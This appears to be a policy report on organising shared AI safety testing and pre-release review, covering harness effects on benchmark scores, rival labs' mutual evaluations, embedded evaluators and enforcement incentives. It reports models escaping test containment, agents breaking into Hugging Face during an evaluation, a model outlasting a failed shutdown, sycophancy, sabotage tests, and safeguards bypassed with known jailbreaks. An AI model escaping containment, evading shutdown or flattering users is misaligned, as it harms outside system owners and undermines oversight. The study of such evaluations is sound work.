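The harness through which a tester runs a model can matter more than the choice of model. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores for the model on the same puzzles with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations, using features OpenAI designed for its own models.

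| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. These scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, and at the "high" level the gap is wider, at 45 points. The model did better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The 99.9% result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

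ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure danger, but scores on a dangerous-capability test could depend on the harness in the same way. If developers had agreed to add safeguards to any model that scored above 80%, this model would have needed them under one harness but not the other. A developer that could choose its harness after seeing both results would have a reason to use the lower score for the safety test and the higher one in its advertisements.

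Companies argue about test harnesses. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) objected that the official harness understated GPT-5.6 Sol's performance because it neither retained the model's reasoning nor condensed long conversations. The objection was technically reasonable, since people who use a model will usually switch on the features that help it, but OpenAI was also disputing its own score. A body that isn't selling a model is in a much better position to decide which setup should count.

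Many journalists then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only the second figure came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW made the same mistake. On the Standard harness, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a large improvement. The body should therefore name the harness next to every score, in the headline as well as the notes.

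Using a single harness for every model isn't enough, because even a neutral one can suit some models better than others. ARC Prize now reports both results, and a safety body should probably do the same, though for a different reason. The common harness is best for comparing companies, but testers should use whichever harness gets the most out of a model when deciding whether it is dangerous, because an attacker would. The members should agree on which result counts for which purpose before anyone runs the test.

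### Rivals that test each other

Developers can test each other's models instead of creating a testing body. OpenAI and Anthropic tried this in June and early July 2025. Each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models and published the results in August. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and ran the same tests on its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

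Much of Anthropic's work relied on an automated auditor, a version of Claude that played a user and tried to elicit bad behaviour from the model being tested. One set of results came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones. Another copy of Claude graded them, usually without being told which model it was grading. Bowman and colleagues found no model that was severely misaligned, meaning disposed to act against its developers' intentions in seriously harmful ways. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were often willing to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily, even when the users seemed delusional.

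OpenAI (2025) reported that the Claude models were good at following their developers' instructions when users tried to override those instructions. The Claude models were weaker than o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to get around their safeguards. On questions meant to catch models inventing facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, which avoided errors but made them less useful.

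Anthropic and OpenAI each published results that favoured the other, which makes the exercise more believable than a press release. Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as its own models overall, and OpenAI gave Claude the best marks in one of its tests. Both companies rightly warned against exact comparisons.

Anthropic had built most of its testing tools for Claude. It ran the OpenAI models through a text-only harness instead of OpenAI's own tool-use system, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of conversations. It also had to leave out o3-pro, which didn't work with its testing tools. The Claude models succeeded much more often in a test of whether models could carry out sabotage unnoticed, but Anthropic attributed most of the difference to how well its setup suited each model. OpenAI's tests were also uneven. In one, human testers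 had found the hostile prompts by attacking particular models, and OpenAI then replayed the prompts on others. Claude's good result could partly mean that nobody had searched for prompts that would work on Claude.

Anthropic's two automated auditors produced different results for o3. In the first auditor's tests, o3 looked better than the Claude models on many measures, including misuse. It showed no such advantage in tests by the second, which chose its own ways to probe the models. If two tools from one company can rank the same models differently, an evaluation by a single rival is a weak basis for a rule.

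The companies also differed on how much effort the tests take. OpenAI found them fairly straightforward to run and thought more standardised software would make them easier. Anthropic wrote that such exercises need "substantial logistical investment" and expected them to remain a small part of its testing. It thought publishing test materials for anyone to use would scale better. Both views are reasons to have somebody maintain common tools.

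Mutual testing between two companies depends on them staying on good terms. According to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, which quotes the news site Techzine, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's special access shortly after the tests in a dispute over terms of use. A neutral body with signed agreements could have continued testing during the dispute.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't seem to have completed another joint test. In September 2026 The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* described talks about a legally binding agreement under which each company would get access to the other's commercial models and promise not to keep data from the tests. Rai's (2026) *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* treats the negotiations as continuing. UDN's *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞* places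 them earlier in the year, and adds that the plan excluded unreleased models and that it was unclear whether the companies had reached a deal.

In July 2026, Elon Musk proposed going further, with leading developers giving competitors a week or two to examine new models before release and holding a call every few weeks about safety. The government would step in only if a company reported a security problem that the developer wasn't trying to fix. Musk argued that officials seldom understand frontier models well enough to judge them, whereas "competitors can keep each other honest" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). He raised the idea again in September.

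Competing developers have the skill to test one another's models and a motive to find faults. They also have a motive to exaggerate those faults or to study a rival's new product, and a week of early access would help them do both. Members of the Frontier Model Forum don't share unreleased models with one another, and Musk's xAI isn't a member. Over time, developers could instead become too lenient, since one that judges a competitor's model harshly can expect the same treatment when its own model is tested.

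The workload would also be heavy. If six developers each released four models a year and every competitor reviewed every model, each company would have to do 20 reviews a year. At one to two weeks per review, that would occupy a team for 20 to 40 weeks. The six companies would carry out 120 reviews in total, compared with 24 for a central body. They could take turns instead, but the result would then depend on which rival did the review.

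MLPerf shows when review by rivals can work. Computer makers that submit results check each other's submissions before MLCommons publishes them, and they have a strong incentive to check carefully. But MLCommons writes the rules, and the disputes are mostly about whether a submission followed them. In AI safety, rivals might usefully check a neutral body's method and calculations without getting access to each other's unreleased models.

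### Governments that test together

In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched an international network of government AI institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In the first of several joint exercises, specialists from the United States, Britain and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on answering from a supplied text without inventing things, and on performance in several languages. They aimed to learn how to test together, not to certify the model.

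In a later exercise, led by Singapore, participants from eight countries and the EU tested two publicly downloadable models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Korean and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. Both automatic graders and people judged the answers. The models' safeguards and the automatic graders both worked better in some languages than in others. A test in English could therefore overstate how safe a model is in other languages, and a translated test could also give wrong results if nobody checked how well the grader worked in that language.

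A third exercise looked at AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cyberattacks. The participants again cared more about method than about ranking models. Such exercises are useful groundwork, but they are too slow to assess a model that a company plans to release next month.

Sharing the work means that each government doesn't have to find its own speakers of every language, and the institutes have no products to sell. But they have limited budgets and answer to politicians. Asianet Newsable reports that some planners of the Standards Authority for Frontier AI doubt that the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has the resources to test frontier models thoroughly. Developers must also trust each government with what it learns, which becomes harder as more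 governments take part. Testing models that anyone can download avoids this problem, which may be why the institutes used them in their early exercises.

### A standing benchmark

MLCommons' AILuminate is closer to a permanent service. It covers everyday hazards such as violent crime, hate, self-harm and bad medical advice. An automatic system of several specially trained models judges each answer, and MLCommons converts the share of bad answers into one of five grades. It compares most systems with a reference based on freely available models. If the reference gives bad answers to 2% of the prompts, a system above 6% is "poor", one between 3% and 6% is "fair", one between 1% and 3% is "good" and one below 1% is "very good". The top grade, "excellent", requires fewer than 0.1% bad answers regardless of the reference's results, and no system earned it at the launch in December 2024.

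The grades are easy to understand, and each additional model costs little to test. But most of them are relative, so a "good" chatbot is roughly as safe as the reference, which may not be very safe. The benchmark shows whether a model gives a bad answer but doesn't measure how much the answer would help a capable criminal. It is more useful to a company choosing a chatbot for its customers than to a government worried about weapons.

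| Way of organising tests | What it saves | Whom one must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual evaluation | Creating a body; developers use tests and staff they already have | A rival, to test fairly and not to exploit what it sees |
| Joint government exercises | Duplicate work on languages and methods | Several governments, to protect secrets and keep politics out |
| Standing benchmark | Building a new test for each model | The consortium that writes the prompts, and its automatic grader |

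These arrangements can complement each other. A joint body could run a standing test with one harness, use the institutes' work on languages and graders, and invite rivals to suggest new lines of attack. It would still have to be careful about its own partnerships. Gray Swan, for example, published safety tests it had developed with Nvidia while also assessing Nvidia's models. There is no sign of favouritism, since Gray Swan pays for its public assessments itself and keeps control of the conclusions, and Nvidia's models were among the worst performers in some of them. A body whose partners scored well would find it harder to prove that it was impartial.

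### When a shared test fails

Tests can themselves cause harm. In 2026 several developers' models reached outside systems during misconfigured tests, some of them run by the same contractor. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were among the companies that confirmed containment failures, and that in some cases models reached live systems. In a separate incident on 20 September, an automatic shutdown failed, and a model kept running for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand.

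Sharing a contractor makes such failures affect every developer at once, though not necessarily more often. Suppose any contractor has a 5% chance each year of making a serious mistake in its setup that affects all its clients. If six developers use six separate contractors, there is a 26% chance (1 − 0.95⁶) that at least one developer has a failure, but almost no chance that all six do. If they share one contractor, there is a 5% chance that all six have a failure. The expected number of affected developers is 0.3 a year in both cases, but a shared failure is worse because it could stop everyone's testing at once and discredit the whole programme.

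A shared contractor also has an advantage if people report mistakes promptly, since one repair then protects every client. The joint body should therefore require a contractor that finds a fault to tell all its clients within a day, even if only one has had an incident. It should also keep a second contractor ready to take over and occasionally have both run the same test, because an error in a shared harness can distort every developer's score without causing a visible incident.

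Containment often fails in the gap between organisations. The developer may assume that the contractor has isolated the test environment, while the contractor assumes that the developer has limited what the model can do. The test agreement should give each of these duties to one named party:

- cutting the test environment off from outside systems, unless the test needs a specific connection that both sides have approved
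- checking the setup before each run, by someone who didn't build it
- watching the run, with the authority to stop it without asking the developer
- stopping the model by hand, with a method that staff have practised and that doesn't rely on the automatic one
- telling the owner of any outside system that the model reaches, and paying for the damage

These duties should also apply to the joint body's own staff. The duties will add cost and delay, and some tests of cyber skills will be less realistic without a live network. The body should accept less realism in most tests, because the owners of outside systems never agreed to take part.

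## Reviewing models before release

A joint test produces a score, but somebody still has to decide whether to release the model. Reviewers can have three levels of power over that decision. An adviser reports its findings to the developer, which then decides. A reviewer that can publish its findings also informs customers, journalists and governments. A reviewer with the power to block can keep a model off the market until the developer fixes it.

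### The procedure, step by step

A review needs the same ten steps whatever power the reviewer has, but the rules have to be stricter when the reviewer can block a release, because both sides then have more to lose from a mistake.

| Step | Advice | Published finding | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The developer asks | A threshold fixed in advance | A threshold that the developer can't change |
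| Notice | Any time before launch | A fixed date, so outsiders notice a missing review | A fixed date, and no release before the review ends |
| Access | Negotiated each time | Negotiated, but the reviewer says what it didn't see | A fixed minimum, without which the model can't pass |
| Time limit | The launch date | A date for publication | A deadline, and a rule for missing it |
| Evidence | Enough to help the developer | Enough for outsiders to follow the reasoning | Enough to defend the decision on appeal |
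| Finding | A private list of problems | A public conclusion with reasons | Pass, pass with conditions, or fail |
| Developer's reply | A conversation | Corrections, and a published disagreement if any | A formal hearing before the decision |
| Decision | The developer's | The developer's, under public pressure | The reviewer's or a government's |
| Appeal | None needed | To correct the public record | To people who took no part in the review |
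| Renewed review | When the developer wants one | After any major change | After any change that undermines the approval |

Deciding which models need review is difficult. In June 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed mandatory tests for models above a certain amount of computing power, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO Amodei seeks tougher AI rules*. Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use, so it can give notice early. But this threshold would miss a model that becomes dangerous through better methods. A threshold based on capability would catch that model, though someone would have to test each model to know whether it crossed the threshold. The body could use both. It could quickly screen any model that uses a lot of computing power or clearly outperforms the developer's previous ones, then do a full review if the screening raises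 concerns.

A time limit needs a rule for what happens when the reviewer misses it. If a missed deadline counts as approval, an overloaded reviewer will let dangerous models through. If it counts as refusal, a slow reviewer can block a model without giving a reason. One solution is to allow a single short extension, after which an outside panel decides within days. The clock should also stop while the developer is withholding access it promised, so that it can't gain by stalling.

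Reviewers must also decide whether to look for evidence that a model is dangerous or to ask whether the developer's evidence shows that it is safe. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, took the second approach in May when it reviewed the section of an Anthropic risk report on the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and questions that were too coarse. This didn't mean the models were dangerous. An adviser can stop at that finding, but a body with the power to block a release has to say in advance whether a model fails when the evidence is inadequate.

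The developer's reply can improve a review or weaken it. When METR reviewed Anthropic's first such report in 2025, it saw drafts with and without redactions and asked for further evidence. METR says that both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result. These exchanges correct mistakes, but readers of the final text can't tell whether the developer persuaded the reviewer or kept pressing until it gave in. The reviewer should therefore record its conclusion before the developer replies, and publish any later change with the reason for it. It should also try to mark each conclusion that depends on evidence the public can't see, as METR did in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

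An appeal shouldn't lift a block automatically, since the model might cause harm before the panel meets. A repeat review should cover only what has changed. If every small repair meant another four-week wait, developers would put off repairs or describe them as something else. Developers might only need to notify the reviewer when they strengthen a filter, but new tools or further training would require new tests.

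### Whether internal use counts as deployment

Developers' own staff often use a model for months before customers can. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* describes three unreleased Anthropic models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that finished training between July and October 2026. METR found that unreleased models like these were behind much of the recent acceleration in the company's research. A review just before release to customers would have come too late to affect that work.

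Some of the worst dangers from an AI model can arise before its release. A thief can steal the model, and the model can help build a more dangerous successor. The model can also attack outsiders, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when, during an evaluation, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Developers can reasonably object that they have to use a model to find out what it can do. Training also produces many intermediate versions, and reviewing each one would be impractical. A better rule would let a small team work with a new model in a closed environment, and require a review before the company uses it widely or uses it to improve future models. The rule should limit the number of copies running as well as the number of employees with access, because 20 researchers could direct thousands of automated agents.

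So internal use should count, but the power to block it is more intrusive than the power to block a sale, because it gives the reviewer partial control over the pace of the company's research. Advice and published findings are easier to introduce at this stage and would give a future regulator some experience to draw on.

### What the government institutes do

Two government institutes already review models before release. In August 2024 the American one, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test major new models before and after release and suggest improvements. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The British one, the AI Security Institute, has worked with CAISI on several reviews.

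A June 2026 executive order by President Trump called for voluntary government access to models but didn't require developers to seek approval, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says Government Should Be Able To Block New* reports.

In their first joint review, in 2024, the institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for its abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and tried to get around its safeguards. Publicly known techniques defeated the safeguards in most cases, which the American institute said was consistent with research on other companies' models. The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before it released the model on 22 October, but customers could not read them until the institutes published the review four weeks later, on 19 November.

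Later reviews led to repairs. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take control of that computer about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. To make this testing possible, OpenAI had given the testers versions of its models with some protections removed.

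None of these findings is known to have stopped a release. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, but it found the two flaws after the product was on sale. Advice works well when a problem takes a day to fix and the developer would be embarrassed to leave it, but it offers much less protection when the fix would take three months and a competitor is about to launch.

### Evaluators inside the company

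A reviewer who first sees a model a month before its release must spend part of that month learning how it works. On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to avoid this by giving outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic, similar to an employee's. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, these "embedded evaluators" would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Secondo Piano News' *L'AI fa paura, freniamo* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same.

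Anthropic has kept part of the promise. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving this access to a team from METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

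The right to publish is narrower than Amodei first suggested. In September he wanted evaluators to publish their main conclusions without editorial control by the company, according to 24 часа's *Шефът на "Антропик": Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект*. Reuters then reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had become more open. Under the final terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require specific redactions. METR can publicly object to the redactions as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

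Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic plans three levels of access, and METR is at the highest. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is at the lowest and needs the company's approval to publish. OpenAI named its four groups of assessors in November, and they face the restrictions on talking to employees described earlier. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi calls the original commitment excellent but thinks neither company has delivered the full employee-like access it promised.

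Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they "cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and he expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic has compared its evaluators to bank examiners, but Krell points out that large banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff.

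Funding is another weakness. Anthropic is also working with the consulting company Accenture, and *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Anthropic will pay Accenture, although it has said publicly that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). METR accepts donations and free use of developers' models, but no payment for its evaluations. A joint body could collect dues from every developer and assign the evaluators, so that no company would choose or pay its own evaluator.

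### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

A separate METR review, which began before Amodei's promise, shows what reviewers can achieve with deep access. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its report on 5 November. The review examined whether the company was developing AI faster than before, not whether a particular model was safe to release. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR interviewed staff and saw data on training, computing power and the performance of unreleased models.

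METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but said this number was very uncertain. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said AI made them up to 12 times faster, because the answers took little thought and one person's productivity is different from a whole company's progress.

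In its review, METR also compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An outsider could hardly have discovered this from the public report alone.

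But readers can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. This is a serious reason, but the company under review shouldn't be the only judge of it. A joint body could appoint someone to read the full and redacted versions, rule on each redaction and check whether the hidden evidence supports the published conclusion.

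The report had no automatic consequences. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed its own safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Four days after the report came out, Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. METR hadn't assessed whether those models were safe, so the release didn't defy its review. But a published finding can reliably affect a release only if a rule sets the consequences in advance.

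### Amodei's call for a power to block

On 30 November, Amodei set out such rules in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His outline for American legislation has five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the development of frontier models. Government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out mandatory tests (InfoCom, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*, 2026). Risk assessments would cover internal training and use as well as release. If a model's capabilities passed certain limits without matching improvements in safeguards, the authorities could block its training or deployment.

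This goes further than his June proposal, which would have let the government block only deployment. He also wants to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones.

Under the proposal, a developer whose model passed review would still be liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care. This is a valuable safeguard, because legal protection for passing would give developers one more reason to want a lenient reviewer.

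The main gap is in enforcement. thezvi supports testing and auditing but points out that the major developers already test their models, and asks how the tests would be enforced. He also worries that a company could follow the wording of a reporting rule while ignoring its purpose. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposal has had an unenthusiastic reception outside Anthropic.

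Anthropic has begun applying weaker versions of the rules to itself. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and has postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei said that no safety incident caused the training delay, and that the extra time had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in internal systems.

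Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that outsiders saw neither the original training date nor any proof of the delay. The 14-day wait also doesn't apply to work on safety and security, and Anthropic decides what belongs in that category. Embedded evaluators could check the delay and the use of this exemption if they can see training schedules and records of how staff use the models. The post adds that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock market prospectus on 26 October. The publication of METR's report therefore can't have prompted that decision, though METR was already working inside the company.

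### What a delay costs

Developers resist long reviews because a lead doesn't last long. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that combines many tests into one capability index, found that the top position changed hands after a median of about seven weeks. A four-week review would take up about 57% of a typical lead, and the 30 days that Hassabis proposed about 61%.

These percentages are only a rough guide to the commercial loss. Many customers don't need the best model or won't switch for a few weeks' advantage. But half of all leads are shorter than the median, and a four-week review would wipe out any shorter than that. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He was defending the company's record at the time, so he had a reason to emphasise the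 sacrifice.

The loss depends heavily on who else has to wait. Suppose A is ready to release the leading model now and its rival B will have a better one in seven weeks.

| Rule | A releases | B releases | A leads for |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | Now | Week 7 | 7 weeks |
| Four-week review for A only | Week 4 | Week 7 | 3 weeks |
| Four-week review for both | Week 4 | Week 11 | 7 weeks |

If each week in the lead is worth an extra $10 million, a review that applies only to A costs it $40 million. If B has to wait too, A still earns $70 million, but four weeks later. A company may therefore sincerely ask for a rule that it won't adopt alone. This may also explain why Anthropic's own waiting period is so much shorter than the one Amodei wants in law, although Anthropic's restricts internal research, not sales.

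Applying the rule to every developer doesn't remove all of its drawbacks. Users get each new model four weeks later, including those who would have used it to find security flaws or treatments. Whoever is leading when the rule starts also stays ahead for four more weeks. The rule protects A only from competitors that have to follow it, so a developer in a country without the rule could overtake A during the review.

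Starting the review earlier reduces the delay for everyone. If embedded evaluators can do three weeks of the four-week review while the developer is still running its own final tests, the review postpones the release by only one week, or 14% of a typical lead. The evaluators would spend that last week checking that the finished model matches the one they examined.

### What happens when models queue

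The advantage of a common rule disappears if some developers wait longer than others. Suppose three developers submit models in the same week to a reviewer with one team. The first can release after four weeks, the second after eight and the third after twelve. The first then has an eight-week head start on the third. That is longer than a typical lead, so the order of the queue could matter more than the quality of the models.

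The body should draw lots to set the review order when submissions arrive together, since any other choice would look like a favour. It could also make all three developers wait until the last review ends, but then everyone would wait twelve weeks. Developers may try to hold a place in the queue by submitting an unfinished model, so a company that makes major changes during a review should lose its place.

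The real solution is to add teams, and the body needs more of them than a simple count suggests. At four weeks each, 24 models a year from six developers would take 96 weeks of work. Two teams have 104 weeks a year between them, but models don't arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random, the average wait before a review begins would eventually reach about 12 weeks. With a third team, it would be about five days. Reviewers would then often look underemployed, and a board trying to cut costs might be tempted to close the third team.

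Licensed outside companies could provide the extra teams. In 2025 the American institute chose Scale AI as its first outside evaluator. In *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, the company promised that developers could test a model once and share the results with several governments' institutes. It also argued that governments alone would struggle to meet the demand for testing, which is plausible, though Scale AI stood to profit from outside testing.

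Four months later Meta bought 49% of Scale AI. A joint body that used Scale AI as a reviewer would have to stop it from reviewing models from Meta's competitors, and probably Meta's own. If Scale AI were one of only three review teams, losing it would gradually raise the average wait from five days towards 12 weeks, so the body should have a replacement under contract before it needs one.

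## Getting members to comply and outsiders to join

A developer that has agreed to submit its models for review can still skip the review. In the earlier example, skipping a four-week review would gain the company $40 million. If it cares only about money, it will comply when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds that gain. With a 25% chance of detection, the penalty must be more than $160 million.

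| Chance of detection | Penalty needed to deter a $40m gain |
|---|---|
| 10% | More than $400m |
| 25% | More than $160m |
| 50% | More than $80m |
| 80% | More than $50m |

A voluntary body can't fine a member more than membership is worth, because the member would resign rather than pay. If membership is worth $10 million a year to a company that expects to stay for five years, the largest fine it will pay is about $50 million. With fines limited to that amount, the body has to detect more than 80% of violations. It might manage this for skipped reviews, which are hard to hide from evaluators inside the company. Detecting that a company had secretly told its own testers not to try very hard would be much more difficult.

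Managers also comply because they think a rule is right or would be ashamed to break it, so the calculation probably overstates the penalty a body needs. But it is a useful check on proposals that rely on goodwill when a lot of money is at stake.

### What a voluntary body can threaten

The easiest threat for the body to make is that it will publicly accuse a developer of breaking the rules. How well this works depends on whether customers, investors and officials react. The body also needs solid evidence, because a false accusation would damage its own reputation.

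Expelling a company ends the body's access to it and its dues. If the company pays 30% of the budget, the body might also have to dismiss staff. Expulsion hurts the company only if membership brings something that it can't get elsewhere.

Insurers and customers can make expulsion expensive by requiring developers to be members. If a developer earns $200 million from contracts with this requirement, a 25% chance of expulsion costs it $50 million on average, which is enough to deter a violation that would gain it $40 million. Each insurer or customer should decide whether to require membership independently, because developers that organised a boycott of a rival would invite an antitrust case.

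The body can also refer a violation to a regulator, which may be able to impose penalties that a private body cannot. A referral works only if the company has broken a law or the regulator has the power to investigate.

### Chemicals: a code without sanctions

American chemical companies tried to manage with almost none of these threats. Public trust in them fell during the 1980s, particularly after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In October 1989 their trade association adopted the Responsible Care safety programme and made it a condition of membership.

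Responsible Care's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. For example, they required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described its approach as gentle, with no force behind it. The association's policy was to remove persistent offenders, but it had removed nobody by the time researchers studied the programme a decade later.

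King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members cut toxic emissions faster than other chemical companies. They used a government database to which American factories must report them, and followed 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. For each year, they estimated how much a factory of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each factory's actual emissions were above or below that estimate. They then averaged these gaps for each company, giving larger factories more weight, and checked how quickly the average improved.

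Members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was statistically significant in the main analysis, but not when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. The stricter test relied on little data, because it could detect an effect only in companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox therefore urged caution about the claim that Responsible Care had slowed its members' improvement, but were more confident that it hadn't sped it up.

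The data have other weaknesses. Members may have reported their emissions more fully than other companies, in which case they would have looked dirtier than they were and may have had fewer easy improvements left. The analysis also explained only a small part of the variation in how fast companies improved.

Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join, as were larger and better-known ones. A poor performer has the most to gain from a programme that makes it look like everyone else. Founders of an AI body should therefore not assume that the developers most eager to join are the most careful.

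The chemical industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members kept improving at about the same pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing attention to non-members.

The industry later made the programme stricter. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it responded to the research by saying that a modern management system had replaced the codes and that outsiders would verify a new security programme. King says in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the industry also changed the programme's leaders and created a system for disciplining and helping companies that fell short. He, Lenox and Ann Terlaak later found that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste.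 King thinks the reforms helped, although he was partly judging a response to his own work.

### Nuclear power: a regulator in the background

American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. INPO sends teams to inspect every plant, and these teams include engineers from other companies' plants. It grades each plant and shares the grades privately with the industry's chief executives, so an executive whose plant is badly run has to face peers who know its grade. The industry's mutual insurer takes the grades into account when it sets premiums.

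The main study of this system is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). According to King and Lenox, Rees considered INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. He gave some of the credit to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which he called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By 2000 INPO had twice shared its assessment of a plant with the commission, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Only two referrals in about 20 years could mean that the threat of referral worked so well that INPO seldom had to use it, or that INPO was reluctant to report its members.

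It is hard to know how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every American nuclear operator belongs to it, so nobody can compare members with non-members the way King and Lenox did for chemical companies. The commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island.

Nuclear companies had less reason than AI developers to hide things from each other. Rees noted that regulation had reduced competition between them. A company that sold electricity in its own region lost little by teaching another to run a reactor safely. An AI body could therefore more easily copy INPO's link to a regulator than INPO's peer reviews.

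### Brokers: compulsory membership

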